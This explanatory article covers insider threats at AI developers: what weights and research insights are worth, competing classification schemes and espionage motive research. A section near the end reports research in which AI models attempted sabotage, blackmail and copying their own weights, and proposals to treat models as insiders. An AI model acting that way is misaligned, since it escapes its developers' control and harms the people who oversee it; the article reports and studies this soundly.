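# Insider Threats at AI Developers: Types and Motives

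## Insiders, model weights and other secrets

An insider threat is the risk that someone an organisation trusts with access will harm it, on purpose or by mistake. Any organisation that keeps secrets faces this risk, but it takes an unusual form at AI developers, the companies that train large models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some of their most valuable property consists of files that are very expensive to produce but cheap to use, and much of the rest is technical knowledge that their staff carry in their heads.

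### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone with trusted access to an organisation's premises, systems, people or information, whether or not they are employed there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Examples include employees, vendors and repair staff, as well as people who only know the firm's prices or plans.

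The most obvious insider at an AI developer is a researcher who designs training runs, but a contractor who spends six months fixing internal software is also one. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so an engineer who maintains a cloud company's servers can be an insider as well. A definition limited to the developer's own payroll would leave out people with physical access to the machines. A former employee whose login still works is an insider too. CISA's wording also covers former employees with no login, because they still remember the work.

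Some security specialists now extend the term "insider" to software. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust told Security Magazine that insiders include AI agents that act with delegated privileges. These agents do have access, but much of what investigators study in human insiders, such as debts, grudges and loyalties, has at best a loose counterpart in a program.

"Insider" applies to everyone with access, and most of them simply do their jobs. An insider threat doesn't require bad intent. CISA's list includes an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a confidential document to a competitor, as well as thieves and saboteurs. The agency's guide for insider-threat programmes, revised in September 2026, covers violence as well as data loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For an AI developer, the main worry is secrets, which an insider may steal, sell or accidentally reveal.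 Lawful whistleblowing is not in itself an insider attack, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists protection for whistleblowers among the measures that make a company more secure.

### What an AI developer has to lose

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. The finished numbers are the model weights. To run the model, a computer also needs the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine with an input to produce an output.

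Nearly all the expense of a model comes before its weights exist. In an earlier study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word-pieces), or about 750 words. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND's researchers thought an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

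A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Anthropic gave this loss of safeguards as its reason for concentrating its security controls on weights. The loss is permanent because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. Citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 described weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

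Model weights have some features that make them easier to protect. They are discrete files, so a company can keep them in a few places and off its employees' laptops. They are also large. RAND estimated that the leading models of 2024 were terabytes in size and expected models to grow. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months. Size offers less protection against someone with physical access to the server, since a portable disk can hold several terabytes.

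Most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights in full. A researcher can query the model or submit a training job through an interface that never releases the weights file. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that access to its weights required authorisation from two people, and that it had limited how fast data could leave its systems. Where such controls work, one employee cannot steal the weights alone.

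The other major asset is algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does by using people's judgements of a model's answers to steer further training. Others make a finished model run faster or on fewer chips. The term excludes public knowledge, model weights and raw data.

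These techniques are valuable because they lower computing costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year, so a company one year ahead in its methods gets nearly three times as much from the same chips as a rival, all else being equal. The figure is an average over many techniques, large and small, and stealing any single one would normally bring a much smaller gain.

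Insights are harder to keep in one place than model weights. The same training recipe may exist as code on a server, a design document, a message thread and something six people remember. If an idea fits into a few sentences, an insider can pass it on in a phone call. A complete training pipeline is harder to pass on by word of mouth because it can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. They cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an idea that was both transformative and compact, though Google researchers published it openly in 2017.

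Anyone with enough hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and skilled staff to carry it out, though someone without these might still sell it to someone who has them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, though not a case of insider theft, illustrates the need for computing power. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computation, partly thanks to better methods, but the company also had a large supply of chips. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, a figure that excluded earlier research, while analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

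It is debatable whether losing model weights or losing research insights is worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, because whoever has them can apply them to successive generations of models. They give the example of a hypothetical adversary that learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public. The adversary would have gained no working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The same study notes that insights can lose their value, because other laboratories may find the technique themselves and some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks. Weights lose value too, since a better model usually follows within months. Only the weights would be of direct use to a criminal group or a government without a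 serious AI industry, but a well-equipped rival laboratory might reasonably prefer the insights. Close study of stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

AI developers also have the ordinary secrets of any large software company. Source code is valuable in its own right and contains many of the developer's insights. Business plans include launch dates and the abilities of unreleased models. Fortune (2026) found details of this kind in draft documents that Anthropic had left unsecured. Customer data can include whatever people and companies type into a model, and its loss harms them at least as much as it harms the developer.

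### Which insiders can take what

Which insiders a developer should worry about depends on whether it is protecting weights or insights. A researcher may know most of what makes the next model better than the last but be unable to copy the weights of either. A cloud engineer works close to the machines that hold the weights but doesn't know how the developer produced them. A contractor's access depends on the task, so someone who repairs the access-control system may matter more than someone with a more senior title.

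A developer can end a former employee's direct access to the weights by cancelling their login on the last day, but the person will still remember what they learned. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's earlier catalogue of attacks on weights to cover insights, they kept most of it and added six entries, including the risk from former employees. Former employees may pass on secrets for money or to advance at a competitor. In many cases, according to the study, they may not recognise that what they know is proprietary. An engineer who solves a problem at a new job the same way they did at the old one may be giving away a trade secret, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

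Elicitation, another of the six, does not require a disloyal insider. A stranger at a conference dinner can steer a friendly technical conversation towards what he wants to know, and a researcher may reveal it without noticing. This method can extract research findings, but not terabytes of model weights. It is made easier by the field's tradition of open discussion, and even researchers are often unsure which findings they can publish and which are protected.

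Few jobs require full read access to weights, but insights must reach the researchers who develop them, the engineers who implement them and often the managers who decide what to fund. RAND observed in 2024 that far more people need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights, and the architecture is small enough for a departing engineer to remember. A company can limit how many people know these secrets by telling each team only what it needs, but its researchers will not get much done if they cannot discuss their work.

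Insiders who cannot read the weights can still help steal them, since real operations usually combine several methods. An employee without access might lend a password to an outside hacker, plug in a device, or describe how the internal network is laid out. An administrator who never opens the weight files may still control who can. More people could therefore help steal the weights than could take them directly, though nobody outside a given company can say how many more.

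RAND consulted 20 specialists for the study of insights, at a workshop in May 2025 and in follow-up exchanges. They repeatedly named the recruitment, manipulation and carelessness of people as the threat that concerned them most. This is informed opinion about what could happen rather than a count of past incidents.

### How often, and how much harm

Ranking insider threats by number of incidents can mislead, because a rare kind of incident may do more total harm than a common one. The expected yearly loss from each kind is the expected number of incidents in a year multiplied by the average harm of each. Suppose a company has 100 misdirected emails a year, at an average cost of $10,000 each, and a one-in-fifty chance each year that an insider steals its model weights, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected yearly loss is $1 million from the emails and $100 million from theft, even though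 the emails are 5,000 times as frequent.

Rare events are also hard to measure. Suppose that ten AI developers each went five years without an insider stealing their weights, for a total of fifty company-years with no theft. If the true risk were 5% per company per year, there would still be about a one in thirteen chance of seeing no thefts (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). The record therefore could not rule out, at the usual 95% standard, a 5% annual risk, which most boards of directors would find alarming. The calculation also assumes that the companies would notice a theft, but they might not, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

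Three questions apply to each type of insider. The first is how common the type is, both among incidents that come to light and, as far as anyone can judge, among those that do not. The second is how much harm a typical case does and how much the worst case could do, which for an AI developer may include harm to people who have never used its products. The third is whether an insider of that type could get at the weights, alone or with outside help, or only at insights, code and plans. When an employee leaves with a folder of design documents, the case is good evidence about access to such documents but much weaker evidence that the employee could have taken the weights.

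## How insiders are classified

Security specialists have never agreed on a list of insider types. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American trade association, complained in *Categories of Insider Threats* that organisations typically make up their own categories, which confuses experts studying the problem. Even the term "insider threat" has two meanings. In American definitions it is the possibility that someone with access will do harm, while in the current British definition it is a person or group.

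Much of the confusion about insider types exists because classification schemes use different criteria. The same employee can correctly be called negligent under one scheme, a thief under another and a recruit under a third.

### State of mind: the US government and CISA

The US government's definition appears in *insider threat*, a glossary entry from NIST, the national standards agency. It defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States, for example through espionage, terrorism or unauthorised disclosure. The definition covers anyone with authorised access, including people who cause harm unknowingly, but does little to sort them into types. *Insider Threat Mitigation* gives a version for organisations in general, from the National Insider Threat Task Force, in which the harm is to the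 organisation. A company needs that version because stolen code can ruin a business without making the country less safe.

CISA divides insiders into several types. A negligent insider knows the security rules and ignores them, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An accidental insider makes a mistake, such as opening an infected attachment. An intentional insider, whom CISA also calls malicious, acts to harm the organisation for personal benefit or out of a grievance. Collusive threats are malicious insiders who work with an outsider, often a criminal group. Third-party threats are typically contractors or vendors.

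These types overlap because they are based on different criteria. "Negligent", "accidental" and "intentional" describe a state of mind, "collusive" describes who the insider works with, and "third-party" describes an employment relationship. A contractor who sells passwords to a gang is therefore an intentional, collusive and third-party threat. The third-party category also includes "indirect" threats, which CISA describes as generally flaws in systems, although a system flaw is not an insider.

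CISA also includes motive in its definition of intent. An employee who leaks documents out of conviction, with no grudge and nothing to gain, acts deliberately but fits the definition poorly. An employee who acts under threat also fits it poorly, and CISA has no type for such employees.

### The act: Carnegie Mellon's case files

Researchers at CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, have collected insider cases since 2001 and now sort them mainly by what the insider did. According to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), the 2009 edition used purpose to separate theft or modification of data for financial gain from theft for business advantage. The 2012 edition replaced these categories with fraud and theft of intellectual property. Sabotage of computer systems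 remained a separate category throughout.

The classification still depends partly on purpose. In the group's textbook, the chapter *Insider Fraud* defines fraud as using IT to alter an organisation's data without authority for personal gain, or to steal information that leads to an identity crime such as credit card fraud. The chapter *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* defines such theft as using IT to steal proprietary information, and includes industrial espionage in the category. Sabotage covers deliberate damage, such as deleting critical data. At an AI developer, copying training code is theft of intellectual property, and corrupting a training run is sabotage.

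In the seventh edition of the guide, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) list seven scenarios: theft of intellectual property, IT sabotage, fraud, misuse of authorised access, national security espionage, workplace violence and unintentional incidents. Unlike the other six, the last is defined by the insider's state of mind rather than the act, since a careless employee and a thief can both expose the same file.

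Espionage at AI companies is harder to classify under this scheme. CERT's 2018 guide left out espionage involving classified national security information, and CERT's textbook puts industrial espionage under theft of intellectual property. A private developer's weights and code are not usually classified, so an engineer who steals them for a foreign government would probably fall into the same category as one who steals them for his own start-up, although the two cases call for very different government responses.

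CERT's researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also studied unintentional insiders, whom they define as people who, without malicious intent, unwittingly cause harm or substantially raise the probability of serious harm later. An employee who leaves a secret document open to the internet fits this definition even if no outsider has found it yet, because the exposure makes later harm more likely. The same work has a category for cases in which an outsider gets in by tricking an employee through phishing or a planted USB drive.

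CERT's two most recent guides define a malicious insider differently. The 2018 edition defines one as an insider who intentionally exceeded or used their access in a way that damaged the organisation's information, systems or workforce. The glossary of the 2021 edition defines one as an insider who has intent to harm. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose but does damage by accident is therefore malicious only under the 2018 definition.

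### The origin of the plan: the UK authority

The British scheme sorts insiders by how they came to act. It comes from a study of insider cases by the UK's technical authority for personnel security, then called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Some insiders join an organisation to abuse their access, and those who do so to spy or steal for someone else are placed agents. Recruited employees join in good faith, but an outsider later persuades, pays or presses them to act. Self-initiated insiders decide to act without an approach from anyone. NPSA reports that 76% of the cases in the study were self-initiated and 6% were deliberate infiltration.

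Those percentages describe a narrower group than "insiders" might suggest. The study used the definition from CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, in which an insider is a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. That definition is unlikely to cover an employee who accidentally left a laptop on a train.

In May 2023 NPSA replaced the definition. An insider is now anyone with past or present access or knowledge, much as in CISA's definition. An insider threat is an insider who intends or is likely to cause harm, and an insider event is an action, deliberate or not, that causes or could cause harm. NPSA explained that the old definition had failed to distinguish everyone with access from the individuals who become a threat. It had also found, in a quick literature review, that most definitions focused on access and left out exploitation. In March 2026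 WaterISAC's *Setting the Foundations* (2026) announced further NPSA guidance on using key terms consistently.

### Betrayal of trust: Martin and Mercer

Paul Martin of Coventry University and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute object in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that the new British definition makes everyone an insider. In that paper and in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and the insider exploits that access or intends to. On this view, insiders are a small minority of the workforce.

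The definition explains why a theft by a colleague differs from the same theft by a hacker, whom the employer never trusted. It is harder to apply to carelessness, because people ordinarily betray others knowingly. But Martin and Mercer define trust as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour, and an employee can fail to meet expectations about behaviour without any bad intention. Whether an engineer who loses a laptop has betrayed her employer therefore depends on whether the test is her intentions or her behaviour.

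### Five dimensions

Taken together, the schemes use five properties that can vary separately.

Intent separates malicious insiders, who knowingly misuse access for gain, for a cause, out of grievance or for another party, from negligent insiders, who do harm through carelessness or by ignoring rules. Awareness is what the person understood. An unwitting insider does not know that someone else is deceiving or using them. Origin is how the plan began, and the insider may be a placed agent, a recruited employee or someone who acted on their own initiative. The act is what the person did, and the beneficiary is whoever gained from it, if anyone.

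Suppose two engineers each decide, unprompted, to copy the same design documents, one to found a company and the other to help a foreign ministry. Their cases differ only in the beneficiary. If the ministry had approached the second engineer first, the origin would also differ, but the act would be the same. Five dimensions with only two values each would allow 2^5 = 32 combinations. Some are impossible, since nobody can intend a harm they do not know they are doing, but the rest still far outnumber the categories in any of the usual lists.

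| Scheme | Intent | Awareness | Origin | Act | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government definition | Any | Witting or unwitting | Not used | Examples only | Not used |
| CISA's types | Main division | Deceived staff count as accidental | Collusion noted, but not who approached whom | Separate list, including violence, espionage, sabotage and theft | Personal benefit is part of "intentional" |
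| CERT's scenarios (Gardner and colleagues) | Malicious or unintentional | Part of the work on unintentional insiders | Not a category | Main division | Partly implied by "national security espionage" and "fraud" |
| UK study (NPSA) | Exploitation of access assumed | Not a division | Main division | Not the main division | Often an outsider, where one placed or recruited the insider |
| Martin and Mercer | Suggested by "betrays" | Unclear | Not used to define insiders | Any potentially harmful behaviour | Not used |

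None of the five separates insiders who can access the weights from those who can access only other secrets, so a developer has to add that distinction from its own knowledge of who has access to what.

### One engineer under five schemes

A hypothetical case shows how much an insider's label depends on the classification scheme. An engineer at an AI developer copies a folder of training code to her personal cloud account so she can work at home, although she knows company rules forbid it. Some months later, she applies for a job at a rival and explains how part of the code works to impress the interviewer. A foreign intelligence officer who has heard about the folder then threatens to tell her employer unless she sends it to him, and she does.

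While the folder stays in her account, she is negligent under CISA's types, because she knows the rule and ignores it. Under the 2018 definitions of the CERT National Insider Threat Center, she is arguably both malicious, because she intentionally exceeded her access in a way that weakened the code's confidentiality, and unintentional, because she raised the probability of serious harm without malicious intent. Under the 2021 glossary she is not malicious, since she does not intend harm, and her case is either an unintentional incident or misuse of authorised access. Under the old British definition she is an insider, of the self-initiated type, only if convenience is an "unauthorised purpose". Under the current one she was an insider from her first day, and the copying is an insider event. The US government's definition for organisations covers her whether or not she understands the danger.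 Martin and Mercer would have to decide whether breaking a rule to get work done amounts to betrayal.

At the job interview she knowingly gives away a secret for her own advantage. Under CISA's scheme she is now intentional, and CISA's page mentions people who steal intellectual property in the hope of advancing their careers. She is not collusive unless the rival set out to get the code from her. The likely CERT category is theft of intellectual property, but the textbook definition requires the use of IT, and she only talked. In practice the researchers seem to apply it less strictly, since Gardner and colleagues count 42 incidents in which information left an organisation by word of mouth. Their glossary creates another difficulty, because she wants a job and does not want to harm anyone. In the British scheme she is still self-initiated, because she applied to the rival without being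 approached. It is now easy to argue that she commits betrayal in Martin and Mercer's sense, and under the federal wording she is witting.

Once the foreign officer is involved, the British scheme classifies her as someone whom an outsider recruited or exploited, yet the folder he wants exists only because of a decision she made alone. Anyone who must give the case a single origin has to choose between his involvement and her earlier decision. CISA's nearest type is collusive, though the word is an odd fit for someone acting out of fear. CERT's category is still theft of intellectual property. US law may treat her more severely, because stealing a trade secret with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent is economic espionage. CISA's page defines that term differently, as obtaining trade secrets from a foreign nation, which would not describe her. Martin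 and Mercer would place her among the most dangerous insiders, those whom a capable outside party recruits and directs.

The company's systems may have recorded only the first copy, because the engineer explained the code in a rival's office and sent the folder from a private account. Most security teams would classify that single event as negligence.

### Where the categories blur

Negligent and unwitting insiders are hard to tell apart because a person can be unaware of different things. They may not know that they are breaking a rule, that harm may follow, or that somebody is using them. The engineer at first knew that she was breaking a rule but gave little thought to the harm. An employee who opens a convincing fake invoice may have broken no rule. CISA classes that employee as "accidental", along with people who mistype an address, even though the fake invoice involves an adversary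 who can try again. Nguyen and Zimmerman, in *Malicious Insider Threats*, separate honest mistakes from lack of care and note that the source of a non-malicious threat affects how to manage it. Deception should have its own category for the same reason.

The term "insider threat" can also cover outsiders who use stolen passwords. Morey Haber divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). In a compromised case, an outsider may do everything under the employee's name without the employee's involvement. *Decoding Insider Threat*, a blog post from the security training company SANS, lists nine scenarios, including a phishing victim and a developer who accidentally left a flaw in a website. If all nine are insider threats, the post argues, the term means little more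 than organisational risk. This is a reasonable objection, and a good reason to check what any published total of "insider incidents" includes before comparing it with another.

Coerced insiders, who act under threat or blackmail, fit none of the usual pairs of categories. They know what they are doing, so they are not "unwitting", but they may dread the result and so lack "intent to harm". Aviv Nahum of Above Security, another of the specialists SecureWorld interviewed, listed them separately from insiders who are unaware that they are helping an attacker. The harder problem is that pressure varies in degree and can be mixed with rewards. A foreign contact may begin with friendly payments and threaten exposure only after the employee has accepted several, so whether the employee seems willing or coerced depends on when the case is examined. The developer loses the same files either way,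 but letting frightened employees confess safely would help with coerced insiders and do little about willing ones.

Intent causes the most trouble for statistics, because outsiders usually learn it late or never. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. An employee who downloads a folder in her last week may want a keepsake or an advantage at a competitor, or she may not have decided. Intent also changes over time. NPSA's *Personnel Security* describes insiders in the UK study who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties shifted later. Intent may even change after the copying, as it did with the invented engineer.

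CERT's researchers deal with this by collecting cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. This gives their labels a firmer basis, but it leaves out insiders who were never caught and those whose employers quietly dismissed them instead of going to court. A court may also find it easier to decide whether someone copied files than why they did it, a difficulty that arose in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. NPSA's current definition, by contrast, counts a person as a threat if they are only "likely" to cause harm. Security staff can then act before any harm occurs, but they will also label some people who would never have caused any. Counts of acts are generally more reliable than counts of intentions because acts such as copying a file leave better evidence.

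### Proposals to count AI systems as insiders

Some researchers now want the term to cover AI systems as well as people. Martin and Mercer would replace "person" with "entity" in their definition. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues make the case for treating AI models as insiders in US government agencies. Models there have authorised access to classified networks, and in research settings models have attempted sabotage, blackmail and the copying of their own weights. They argue that because the usual American definitions do not require malice, a model can be treated as an insider without settling whether it has intentions. Most of those definitions do refer to a "person", however, so existing programmes may miss models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues concede that behaviour in adversarial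 tests need not carry over to deployment, and Martin and Mercer accept that several known cases can be explained without any human-like intent to deceive. Gardner and colleagues restrict "workforce member" to human beings, and CISA's revised guide of September 2026 deals with AI only as a means of manipulating or deceiving people, according to SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine. The analogy between models and human insiders is useful for access and acts, since a model that leaks a file does much the same damage as an employee who does. It is much weaker for origin and motive. The research on why insiders act concerns people, and "insider" below means a human being.

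## What moves insiders: motive frameworks and espionage records

Most of what researchers know about insiders' motives comes from studying spies. Governments prosecute spies, journalists write books about them, and intelligence services study them to catch spies at home and recruit them abroad. An engineer who takes training code to a new job seldom gets that much attention. The main theories of motive were therefore first developed to explain espionage, and parts of them fit a technology company badly.

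### MICE

The usual starting point is MICE, short for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Intelligence officers use this list to think about how to approach a potential agent, their word for someone who agrees to spy for them. *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how American intelligence has trained officers to recruit agents.

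The money motive includes wanting what money can buy, such as a child's education or a way out of debt. Burkett gives the example of Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the Americans from 1953 so that he could keep both a wife and a mistress. Aldrich Ames of the CIA sold American secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million. AI researchers earn far more than either man did in his government job, but a well-paid engineer can still have debts. Contractors may earn ordinary wages, and criminal groups offer employees cash for access.

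Ideology motivates insiders who believe in the other side's cause. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and lived on her government salary. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union from inside British intelligence, also without pay. Their agencies repeatedly promoted them. Staff at AI developers often hold strong views about the technology, and one might decide that everyone should have a model's weights, or that the company is too reckless to be the only one with them.

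Coercion means threats or blackmail, and some versions of the list have "compromise" instead. The KGB was notorious for sexual entrapment. Compromise can also begin with the target's own mistake, when someone in trouble believes that only a foreign intelligence service can save them from punishment. At an AI developer, a government that wants the technology might pressure an employee through relatives who live under its rule, or an outsider who learns of an employee's earlier breach of the rules might use it to pressure them.

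Ego is the wish to feel important. Burkett also includes revenge under ego, citing examples such as a military officer whose superiors passed him over and an intelligence officer sidelined for drinking. A researcher who lost an argument over computing power, or whose name is missing from an important paper, might find a rival's admiration hard to resist. The E can also stand for excitement, but Burkett doubts that it lasts, because an agent must keep doing an ordinary job well while secretly doing a second one, and the work is mostly dull.

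### Motives that fit the list badly

Grievance doesn't fit well under ego, because people can resent real mistreatment without being vain. It may also lead to a different kind of harm, namely sabotage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders, mostly from US federal criminal cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property. Only 51 showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of those committed sabotage. An AI developer with an angry administrator should worry about sabotage of its training runs at least as much as theft of its weights.

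Insiders are often motivated by both anger and money. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes a Lockheed engineer named Charlton who disliked the terms of his early retirement in 1989 and left with a cache of classified Navy documents. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to a buyer that turned out to be the FBI. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011, retired, and took technical data that could have helped someone disrupt military satellites. He sold it to an undercover agent for $5,000. Both men already had the material when they looked for a buyer, and an aggrieved engineer leaving an AI company could likewise take design documents and try to sell them later.

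Herbig uses the term "divided loyalty" for an American citizen's commitment to another country or cause that they put before the United States. The term includes both ideology and affection. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal who had grown up in British Palestine, let an Israeli official photograph about 150 documents between 1979 and 1985. He told the court he thought he was "helping the state of Israel without harming the United States". Similarly, an AI researcher may want laboratories in another country to do well without wishing to harm their own employer.

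People also spy to please someone. Herbig calls this motive ingratiation, though the spies usually describe it as helping. Nathaniel Nicholson, for instance, was helping his imprisoned father. At an AI developer, the everyday version arises when a friend at another laboratory who has been stuck on a problem for a month asks an employee for a hint.

The MICE framework includes thrill as a motive only in versions where the E stands for excitement. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, enjoyed beating the system. At an AI developer, an insider who sees access controls as a puzzle could be tempted to bypass them, even with no plan for the files.

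MICE leaves out the belief that one owns one's work. An engineer who spent two years on a data pipeline may copy it on her last day without feeling that she is stealing. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, ran a laboratory that worked on drones under an Air Force contract. Despite warnings that he was breaking the law, he gave graduate students from China and Iran access to the research and took documents to China to present the findings. A court sentenced him to four years in prison. Whatever his reasons, he acted as if the research were his to share. Many AI researchers come from universities and may feel the same about a technique they invented, though few are likely to feel it about a weights file, which takes a large team and a lot of hardware to produce.

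An employee might also become attached to an AI model and copy its weights to keep it from being retired, though no such case has been recorded so far.

### From MICE to RASCLS

Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness, partly for practical reasons. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, warned its recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. During the Cold War that advice lost much of its influence, and most officers came to think of money first. An officer who thinks in terms of MICE looks for weaknesses and uses them to try to control the agent, for instance by holding back payments. A committed agent treated this way starts to feel like hired help and provides worse information.

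He also argues, mainly using the example of Ames, that the categories are too crude to explain any particular person. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to avoid bankruptcy, planning a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him. Cherkashin then said that Moscow's only concern was Ames's safety, and asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who might report him to the CIA. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had not planned to hand over this list, and his need for money doesn't explain why he did.

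Burkett's replacement is RASCLS, an acronym for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in 1984. Reciprocation is the urge to repay favours. A recruiter who helps with a visa has a reason to meet again and can later ask for something in return. A recruiter can also make a large request and then a smaller one, so that the other person feels obliged to compromise too. Cialdini noticed this when a Boy Scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket, then a one-dollar chocolate bar, and he bought two bars even though he says he doesn't like chocolate. Authority is the tendency to go along with people who seem powerful, so a recruiter may claim to be able to hire well-paid consultants. Scarcity makes an offer more attractive because it may soon disappear.

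Commitment and consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. A recruiter might first ask for an internal telephone directory, and anyone who hands it over will find the next request harder to refuse. Burkett gives an example from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to write that life in the United States was imperfect, then to expand on the statement and defend it. Some eventually confessed to war crimes they had not committed. Liking is the preference for people who resemble and flatter us. Social proof is the habit of judging what is normal by what others do, so a recruiter mentions earlier partners who did the same thing safely.

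A case in Herbig's study shows how several of these can work together. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer in Louisiana, was struggling to start a consulting business in the late 1990s. Tai Shen Kuo, whom he knew from the country club, offered him $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper he wrote for a friend in Hong Kong. The friend worked for the Chinese government. Fondren, who never had any other clients, wrote 30 papers by 2008. Some of those he wrote after returning to a Pentagon job in 2001 contained classified information. An AI researcher's involvement could begin in a similar way, with a fee for a short paper on trends in model training, although most such invitations are legitimate.

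RASCLS explains better than MICE how a small favour grows into a crime, but it is a theory of persuasion and explains little about insiders whom nobody persuaded, such as Ames, who began by volunteering. The evidence that it applies to espionage is also weaker than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's experiments involved requests with far less at stake than a prison sentence, and Burkett applies the principles to famous cases whose outcomes he already knows. He gives no figures for approaches that used the same methods and failed.

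Other critics think that both lists are too superficial. Irvin argues that the usual categories are only ways of expressing a private motivation that comes from the spy's sense of self. Similarly, Ames later said that the money mattered to him because it showed he was not a failure. A psychiatrist cited by Herbig interviewed three convicted spies and concluded that the underlying motive is most often an intolerable feeling of failure. That may well be true of those three, but many people feel like failures at some point, and an employer could do little with the information.

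### What the American files show

The largest public record of spies' motives comes from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Its 2017 study by Herbig covers 209 American citizens who began spying, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest defected, died, received immunity or otherwise avoided conviction despite clear evidence against them. Over the years, several coders used a detailed codebook to classify the cases from press reports, books and other mostly open sources. When a person had several motives, the coders marked one as primary, which Herbig acknowledges was a subjective judgement.

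The table groups people by when they began. The percentages are shares of people, worked out from Herbig's counts.

| Motive | Sole or primary motive, all 209 | Any part of the motive, 1947–1979 (68 people) | Any part, 1980–1989 (74 people) | Any part, 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 (49%) | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 52 (25%) | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 27 (13%) | 25% | 30% | 30% |
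| Ingratiation | 19 (9%) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Coercion | 5 (2%) | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Thrills | 2 (1%) | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (1%) | 3% | 9% | 27% |

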